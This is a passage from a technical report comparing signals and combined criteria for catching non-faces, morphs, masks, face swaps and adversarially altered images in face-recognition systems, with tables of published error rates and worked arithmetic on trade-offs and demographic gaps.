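The extra step helps modestly on the harder set if the blending method preserves identity, which StyleGAN2-ADA apparently does less well. It also requires both images. The landmark version has an equal error rate of 8.6%, but when it is set to miss only 1% of the FEI morphs, it wrongly flags 43% of genuine pairs.

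*TetraLoss* (2024) describes a "morphing attack paradox", in which more accurate face-recognition systems are more vulnerable to morphs. It proposes a training loss that separates a morph's embedding from those of the people whose faces it combines, but only someone who trains the network can use this loss.

### Attacks absent from the detector's training

Morph detectors can learn the artifacts of particular morphing software and then fail on morphs made with other software. Ibsen and colleagues avoided this by training only on genuine pairs of photographs. They subtract the ArcFace embedding of one photograph from that of the other and give the difference to a one-class model, which learns how much a person's embedding normally changes with age, lighting and pose. The model flags larger or more unusual changes as attacks. The method requires one photograph in each pair to be trustworthy.

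Every attack in the following table was therefore new to the detector. Where there are two figures, they come from two sets of photographs.

| Attack | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Custom silicone mask | 0% |
| Face swap, compared with the person whose head it is | 0% and 0.6% |
| Face swap, compared with the person whose face it borrows | 0.2% and 0.7% |
| Make-up imitating another person | 3.6% |
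| Morph | 2.2% and 5.6% |
| Retouching | 17.7% and 24.5% |

These are good results for attacks the detector wasn't trained on, although Ibsen and colleagues warn that they had relatively few images of physical attacks. The error is higher for attacks that change the person's identity less. Retouching, which might slim the nose and enlarge the mouth, is the hardest to detect. However, a retouched picture still shows the same person, so a match is arguably correct.

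The detector may do little more than measure similarity. When two embeddings have length one, the size of their difference depends only on the angle between them, so it carries the same information as the match score. Three very different one-class models had average error rates between 4.23% and 4.26%, which suggests that they all relied on something simple. Ibsen and colleagues don't report results for cosine similarity alone, but Jin and colleagues' results show that it can detect many morphs.

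If so, the error rates for face swaps and silicone masks are low mostly because these were poor copies. A face swap that faithfully reproduced the borrowed face would have nearly the same embedding as that person's photographs, so the detector would miss it. It would probably miss a good print for the same reason.

### Images altered to copy an embedding

Someone can also optimize an image so that its embedding resembles a chosen person's. If the two embeddings had the same direction and norm, no detector that uses only the embedding could tell them apart. Real matches are only approximate, and an embedding that matches in direction might still have an unusual norm. Measuring distance from the unrecognizable-face cluster offers little protection against any input whose embedding is this close to a clear face's.

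Altered images don't always have this effect on a network other than the one they were made for. *DeepFace-EMD* searched LFW with 4,069 faces that had been altered to mislead face verification. The top match was still the right person for 93.5% of them with ArcFace, 96.5% with CosFace and 95.3% with FaceNet. ArcFace scored 98.5% on unaltered photographs in a slightly different test. Most of these images thus had ordinary, correct embeddings in all three networks, and there was little for an embedding-only detector to find. (Such differences are one reason to compare two networks.)

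Ibsen and colleagues cite FaceGuard, a detection system that reached 99.81% accuracy on altered images from six tools that were new to it. That result doesn't show that embeddings alone would be enough for detection. Their own experiments also leave out attackers who know how the detector works and could optimize against both the detector and the matcher.

### Which signals should catch which inputs

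In this table, "measured" means an experiment on face-recognition networks supports the entry, and "expected" means the entry follows from arguments earlier in this report. "Missed" means the signal should look normal. Matching includes comparison with a trusted photograph where one exists.

| Input | Norm | Cluster distance | Density | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textured non-face | Measured: overlaps with faces | Unknown | Unknown | Measured: often lower scores, with much overlap |
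| Blank crop | Expected: short | Expected: caught | Expected: missed if the references include blank crops | Expected: caught unless the gallery includes a hub |
| Face degraded beyond recognition | Measured: helps | Measured: caught | Measured: partly caught, using inner layers | Measured: can match other degraded faces |
| Cartoon | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Measured only between cartoons |
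| Painting | Unknown | Unknown | Expected: some missed | Measured only between paintings |
| Statue | Unknown | Unknown | Expected: some missed | Unknown |
| Animal face | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Heavily covered face | Expected: unreliable | Measured: caught if severe | Unknown | Measured: often finds the wrong person |
| Good print or replay | Expected: missed | Expected: missed | Expected: missed | Expected: missed |
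| Silicone mask or face swap | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Measured: caught, using embedding differences |
| Morph | Unknown | Expected: missed | Expected: missed | Measured: 0.4% to 11% equal error rate |
| Realistic synthetic face | Expected: missed | Expected: missed | Expected: missed | Expected: "no match", as for a stranger |
| Image altered to copy an embedding | Expected: missed if the length is copied too | Expected: missed | Expected: missed | Expected: missed |

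## Do combined criteria work better than one?

Each signal misses some inputs that another might catch. For example, a textured non-face can have a long embedding but a low match score. Several methods therefore combine signals, and most of them recognize faces better as a result. Few studies have tested whether these methods also catch more non-faces, and some arithmetic shows why they might not.

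### Two checks in a row

Suppose a detector passes 30% of non-faces and the matcher falsely accepts 1% of all non-faces. If the system accepts only inputs that pass both, and the two make independent errors, it accepts 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.3% of non-faces. If the detector passes every non-face that the matcher accepts, the rate is still 1%, as with the matcher alone.

The second check also costs some real users their access. Suppose the detector rejects 5% of photographs of enrolled people and the matcher rejects 3%:

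| Rule, with independent errors | Non-faces accepted | Enrolled people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher alone | 1% | 3% |
| Reject if either objects | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Reject only if both object | 30.7% | 0.15% |

Rejecting an input only if it fails both tests makes little sense when one test is the matcher, because the system would accept any stranger whose face passes the detector. The rule is more reasonable with two detectors. An operator could reject a crop only if its embedding is both short and far from known faces, which would avoid rejecting many real faces in unusual poses. But a non-face would then have to pass only one of the two tests to be accepted.

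Most combined systems reject an input if it fails either check. Examples are Deng and colleagues' recognizability threshold, the two-stage filter in *Domain Feature Collapse*, and a match threshold with a required gap between the best-matching and second-best-matching people. The face detector is also a first check, and Deng and colleagues point out that developers usually train it separately from the recognizer, on different data. The detector has therefore already misclassified any non-face that reaches the embedding network. An operator should measure the 30% on non-faces that the detector accepted, not on random pictures.

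### Errors that go together

Two checks that use the same vector are probably not independent. A non-face that matches Ann has an embedding close to hers, so a detector that uses direction will probably pass it, as it would pass Ann. The share of non-faces that pass both checks therefore depends on how many of the matching non-faces the detector stops. If 100 out of 10,000 non-faces match someone and the detector passes 90 of those 100, the combined rate is 0.9%, even if the detector stops 70% of non-faces overall.

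Embedding length should be a better criterion to combine with the match score, because the score doesn't depend on length. But in the campus test by Vareto and colleagues, the embedding lengths of background patches overlapped considerably with those of faces.

Fewer enrolled people are wrongly rejected when the two checks make errors on the same photographs. A badly blurred photograph, for example, may fail both checks but adds only one rejection to the total. If the matcher wrongly rejects 3% of enrolled people and all of them are among the 5% wrongly rejected by the detector, the combination rejects 5%, compared with 7.9% if the errors were independent.

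### Would a higher match threshold do as well?

The table overstates the benefit of combining the two checks, because an operator could raise the matcher's threshold until it alone also rejected 7.9% of enrolled people. If the scores of enrolled people and of non-faces follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, this would cut the share of non-faces accepted from 1% to 0.26%, slightly below the 0.3% accepted with both checks.

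If the detector still passes 30% of non-faces but rejects only 1% of enrolled people, the combination accepts 0.3% of non-faces and rejects 4.0% of enrolled people. The matcher alone would accept 0.71% of non-faces at the same 4.0% rejection rate, so this detector is worth having.

The trade-off also depends on how rare non-faces are. If a door camera produces a million crops, of which 1,000 are non-faces and the rest show enrolled people, adding the original detector prevents about seven false acceptances but turns away about 48,000 more enrolled people.

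### Predicted uncertainty and length

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reliable Face Recognition*, by Chang Yu and three co-authors, presents a method for detecting face-detector mistakes and low-quality faces. It combines the embedding's length with a predicted uncertainty, which may add information that an operator couldn't recover from a stored embedding. The method needs no labelled out-of-domain images, so nobody has to guess in advance which non-faces will turn up.

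The paper's abstract claims that the method detects these inputs reliably and improves recognition, but it gives no error rates and doesn't compare the combination with either signal alone. The two signals may mostly pick out the same blurred faces, in which case combining them would gain little. In the tests by Kail and colleagues, embedding length and the variances of Probabilistic Face Embeddings were about equally good at picking out difficult pairs.

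*Improving Training and Inference of Face Recognition Models via Random Temperature Scaling* uses a single framework to estimate uncertainty and detect out-of-distribution inputs. It treats the softmax temperature, the number that divides the logits, as a random variable representing the amount of uncertainty noise in the classification. ArcFace uses a fixed temperature of 1/64, the inverse of its scale of 64.

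*Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss* (Noh, Jeong and Lee, 2023) combines the embedding's norm with Mahalanobis distance for image networks in general. On rescaled embeddings, Mahalanobis distance depends only on direction, so adding the norm makes use of the whole vector but adds no information from outside it.

### Quality inside the match score

QMagFace adjusts the match score instead of adding a second check. Terhörst, Ihlefeld and colleagues (2023), in *QMagFace*, start from MagFace networks, whose training makes an embedding's length indicate image quality. For two images with cosine similarity $s$ and embedding lengths $q_1$ and $q_2$, the new score is

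$$\hat s=s+\min(0,\ \beta s-\alpha)\cdot\min(q_1,q_2).$$

For the 100-layer network, $\alpha=0.0774$ and $\beta=0.1259$. The correction is therefore zero when $s$ is above about 0.61 and negative below that.

The correction is larger when both images are good. Two clear photographs of the same person should be very similar, so a moderate similarity suggests two different people. If one photograph is blurred, the blur may explain it. For example, a pair with a cosine of 0.40 gets a new score of −0.41 if its shorter embedding has length 30, but 0.13 if it has length 10.

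This does the opposite of a check that rejects poor images, and it could make a non-face with a short embedding more likely to be accepted. Suppose a wallpaper crop with an embedding of length 10 has a cosine of 0.40 with Ann's enrolled picture, and a clear photograph of Ann from twenty years ago has a cosine of 0.45. The embeddings of Ann's two pictures both have length 30. Plain cosine ranks her old photograph above the wallpaper. QMagFace gives the photograph −0.17 and the wallpaper 0.13, so any threshold that accepts the photograph also accepts the wallpaper.

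On faces, the adjustment mostly helps. Terhörst and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on Adience, a set of 26,000 face images of widely varying quality, and tested the result on other datasets. The table gives the FNMR of the 100-layer network:

| Test | FMR | MagFace | QMagFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 1 in 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.22% |
| ColorFeret | 1 in 1,000 | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| IJB-C | 1 in 1,000 | 2.8% | 2.4% |
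| IJB-C | 1 in 10,000 | 4.0% | 3.8% |

In the fullest comparison, across three datasets, QMagFace improved all 21 measures for this network and 38 of 42 for two smaller ones. Terhörst and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the smaller networks' worse estimates of quality. They also expect the benefit to shrink at very strict settings, such as an FMR of one in 10 million.

The results are less encouraging on XQLFW, even though one might expect a quality adjustment to help most there because each pair contains one photograph much worse than the other. Accuracy rose only from 83.90% to 83.95% with the 100-layer network and fell from 69.6% to 68.6% with the 18-layer one. Belabbaci and colleagues also apply their criticism of embedding length to QMagFace's quality estimate. If blur lengthens Ann's embedding, QMagFace will rate her blurred photograph as clear and lower her score too much.

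QMagFace uses the quality of the enrolled photograph, which can't be measured from the probe's vector. Even a perfect probe can give an unreliable score if that photograph is bad.

### A sharp probe between two enrolled people

Image quality does not help when a sharp photograph resembles two enrolled people about equally. *Holistic Uncertainty Estimation For Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, 2024) describes HolUE, which combines image quality with the probe's position relative to the gallery.

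The gallery part, called GalUE, is a Bayesian model. Before seeing the probe, it gives a 50% chance that the person isn't enrolled and divides the other 50% equally among the enrolled people. It assumes that each enrolled person's embeddings cluster around their template and that an unenrolled person's embedding can point anywhere. If the probe has cosine $s_c$ with person $c$, the probability that it shows that person works out as

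$$p_c=\frac{e^{\kappa(s_c-\tau)}}{1+\sum_j e^{\kappa(s_j-\tau)}},$$

where $\kappa$ describes how tight the clusters are and $\tau$ is the match threshold. The 1 in the denominator represents "not enrolled". The model makes the same decisions as an ordinary threshold, but the highest probability also shows how sure it is.

Suppose, with invented values, that $\kappa=20$ and $\tau=0.3$. A sharp probe has a cosine of 0.60 with Ann and 0.10 with Bob. The model gives Ann a probability of 99.7%. If the cosine with Bob is 0.58 instead, Ann's probability falls to 60% and Bob's rises to 40%. An ordinary threshold accepts both probes as Ann, and both would get excellent quality scores.

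The quality part covers a different mistake. If a blurred photograph of Ann lands far from every template, GalUE is nearly certain that the person is not enrolled, and it is wrong. HolUE therefore also uses SCF, a network that predicts how widely the true embedding might vary for a given image. In theory, it averages GalUE's probabilities over all these possible embeddings:

$$p(c\mid x)=\int p(c\mid z)\,p(z\mid x)\,dz,$$

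where $x$ is the image and $z$ a possible embedding. It then measures how far the result has moved from the initial 50–50 belief. An image that barely changes that belief is uncertain.

In practice, HolUE approximates the integral using only the most likely embedding and splits the result into a gallery term and a quality term. Both terms come from the Bayesian model, but a small neural network trained on validation data combines them to predict recognition errors.

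Erlygin tested how well each measure identifies errors when the system rejects up to half the probes. A score of 0 means the measure does no better than rejecting at random, and 1 means it rejects the errors first. "Distance from threshold" is $|s-\tau|$ for the best match.

| Test, and share of strangers accepted at first | Quality (SCF) | Distance from threshold | GalUE | HolUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
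| IJB-C, 5% | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| IJB-C, 10% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| IJB-C, 20% | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| IJB-B, 5% | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| IJB-B, 10% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| IJB-B, 20% | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

HolUE beats both of its parts in five of the six tests, sometimes by a lot. This is the best evidence here that a combination can beat its parts. The exception is IJB-B at 10%, where GalUE alone does clearly better.

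GalUE is only slightly better than the plain distance from the threshold, so probes that fall between two enrolled people probably cause few of the errors in these benchmarks. They could matter more in a gallery with many relatives.

How the parts are combined matters a great deal, and a poor combination can do worse than the better part alone. When Erlygin standardized the two terms on validation data and added them, the IJB-C scores were 0.52, 0.26 and 0.47, well below those of GalUE alone.

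The tests used probes of enrolled and unenrolled people but no non-face images. GalUE rejects a wallpaper crop with high confidence if its embedding is far from those of everyone enrolled, which is fine. But if the embedding is close to Ann's and far from everyone else's, GalUE identifies the crop as Ann with high confidence, and only the quality term could lower that confidence.

### Distance multiplied by length

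In *Axial Sphere Loss*, Vareto and Schwartz (2025) train an adapter whose output has one coordinate for each enrolled person. Training pushes each enrolled person's photographs towards a point 10 units along that person's axis, and faces of unenrolled people towards the origin.

The adapter then replaces each fixed point with a template $t_g$, the average output for person $g$'s photographs. For a probe with output $y$, let $d_g$ be its distance from $t_g$, and let $\pi_g=e^{-d_g}/\sum_j e^{-d_j}$, which is close to 1 if person $g$ is much nearer than anyone else. The acceptance score is

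$$\rho_g=\big(\max_j\delta_j-\delta_g\big)\,\lVert y\rVert,\qquad \delta_g=d_g(1-\pi_g).$$

The system accepts the best-scoring person if that score exceeds a threshold. For a gallery of Ann, Bob and Carol, with their templates exactly 10 units along the axes, the best scores for three invented probes are:

| Adapter output | Distance term | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1, 0), close to Ann | 13.5 | 9.1 | 122 |
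| (7, 7, 0), between Ann and Bob | 10.2 | 9.9 | 101 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0), close to the origin | 3.8 | 0.9 | 3.4 |

The first and third outputs point in the same direction, so cosine similarity can't separate them, but their scores differ by a factor of about 36. The distance term alone separates them by a factor of 3.6 because it uses outputs that haven't been rescaled, so multiplying by the length counts the length twice.

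The rule hardly penalizes the probe between Ann and Bob, but training may make such outputs rare. When a dataset has no faces of unenrolled people for training, Vareto and Schwartz make substitutes by blending the embeddings of two similar enrolled people. The adapter then learns to give short outputs to some embeddings that lie between two enrolled people.

The next table shows the share of enrolled probes identified correctly when the system accepts 1% of strangers. All the adapters used ArcFace embeddings. Class Anchor Clustering also trains towards fixed points, but without unenrolled faces.

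| Training loss | LFW | IJB-C | UCCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axial Sphere Loss | 94% | 78% | 55% |
| Class Anchor Clustering | 84% | 73% | 53% |
| Maximal entropy | 87% | 59% | 12% |

Vareto and Schwartz changed both the training and the scoring rule and don't report results without the length factor, so we can't tell from the gains whether multiplying by length helps. The main comparison also omits unadapted ArcFace embeddings, which is a serious gap. In the 2023 tests by Vareto and colleagues, these embeddings did about as well as the new adapter on IJB-C, and much better on UCCS, at the same 1% setting. The two studies set up their tests differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they give reason to ask whether the new adapter beats using no adapter.

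UCCS includes real face-detector mistakes, but Vareto and Schwartz removed them because including them made the task easier and raised the results. This suggests that the systems rejected non-faces more readily than strangers, as DaliFace did in the watchlist test. With the mistakes removed, the published figures don't measure how many non-faces the product rule catches.

At test time, an adapter receives only the original embedding. It can use information about the gallery and other faces from its training, but it can't recover image information that the embedding has lost.

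### A second network's embedding

A second face-recognition network can provide new information about the image. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) compares the embeddings that two networks produce from the same image. The aim is to detect *backdoors*, which an attacker plants during training so that a chosen pattern makes the network mistake one person for another.

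Embeddings from two networks aren't directly comparable, so Unnervik and colleagues first learn a linear translation from one network's embeddings to the other's:

$$\tilde e=We_1+c,$$

where the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ make $\tilde e$ as similar as possible to the second network's embedding $e_2$ on ordinary faces. About 13,000 unlabelled photographs were enough. The agreement score for a new image is the cosine between $\tilde e$ and $e_2$, and a low score is suspicious. The method needs only the two embeddings, so it also works with closed commercial software.

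The thresholds were set on clean photographs from FFHQ, a collection of high-quality face photographs, and the test photographs had a checkerboard on the cheek. One pair of networks included a FaceNet with a backdoor triggered by the checkerboard, and the other pair had no backdoor.

| Clean faces rejected | Checkerboard images missed, with backdoor | Checkerboard images flagged, without backdoor |
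|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 75.6% | 0% |
| 1% | 36.6% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 31.1% |

The method catches nearly all the attacks, but only if the operator accepts rejecting 5% of clean faces. For an out-of-domain detector, the last column is more interesting. At the 5% setting, the pair without a backdoor disagreed about 31% of the checkerboard images, so an odd patch on a face may be enough to make two honest networks disagree. (The checkerboard images came from a different dataset than the clean ones, which may explain part of the difference.)

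The networks might disagree even more on wallpaper. The translation is fitted only to faces, so it doesn't necessarily align the networks' embeddings of anything else. If one network places a wallpaper crop near Ann, the other may well place it elsewhere. But model pairing could miss blurred or blank images. Deng and colleagues found that largely the same unrecognizable images clustered together in several networks, and the translation might map one network's cluster onto the other's. Unnervik and colleagues did not test either case.

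*Probabilistic Knowledge Distillation of Face Ensembles* (Xu, 2023) applies a similar idea directly to non-faces. The method treats several face networks as random draws and divides their uncertainty about an image into two parts. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from flaws in the image, such as blur, that would leave any network unsure. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the networks' limited knowledge and shows up as disagreement between them. Xu proposes using epistemic uncertainty to tell non-faces from faces. A blurred face should have high aleatoric uncertainty, while even a sharp image of wallpaper could have high epistemic uncertainty.

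Model pairing requires running each image through two networks. Xu avoids this by training a single network to imitate the ensemble, including its uncertainty, but this network still takes the image as input. An operator who deleted the photographs after enrolment can't use either method on old templates.

### Are the comparisons fair?

A combination deserves credit only if it beats its best component on new data at the same cost to real users.

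| Method | Tuned on separate data? | Same cost as the alternative? | Non-faces tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMagFace | Yes, on Adience | Yes, same FMR and no images rejected beforehand | No |
| HolUE | Yes, on part of MS1MV2 | Yes, same share of probes rejected | No |
| Distance times length | Partly: main settings chosen on LFW | Same share of strangers accepted, but no test without the length factor | No, removed from UCCS |
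| Model pairing | Yes, on FFHQ | No comparison with a single network | No |

QMagFace and HolUE have the fairest comparisons, and both mostly improve on their components. But the tests of QMagFace and the product rule use thresholds chosen to give a particular error rate on the test data, and an operator can't choose thresholds that way. Unnervik and colleagues fixed their thresholds in advance, but they used photographs much cleaner than those from most cameras.

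The main results for these four methods don't break down rejections by demographic group, although Terhörst and colleagues warn that biased quality estimates could make matching decisions discriminatory. Combining two checks can widen a gap between groups. Suppose the detector and the matcher each reject 2% of most users, but in a group that makes up a tenth of all users, the detector rejects 10% and the matcher 6%. If their errors are independent, the combined system rejects 4.0% of the majority and 15.4% of the smaller group. This gap can't be seen from the overall rejection rate of 5.1%.
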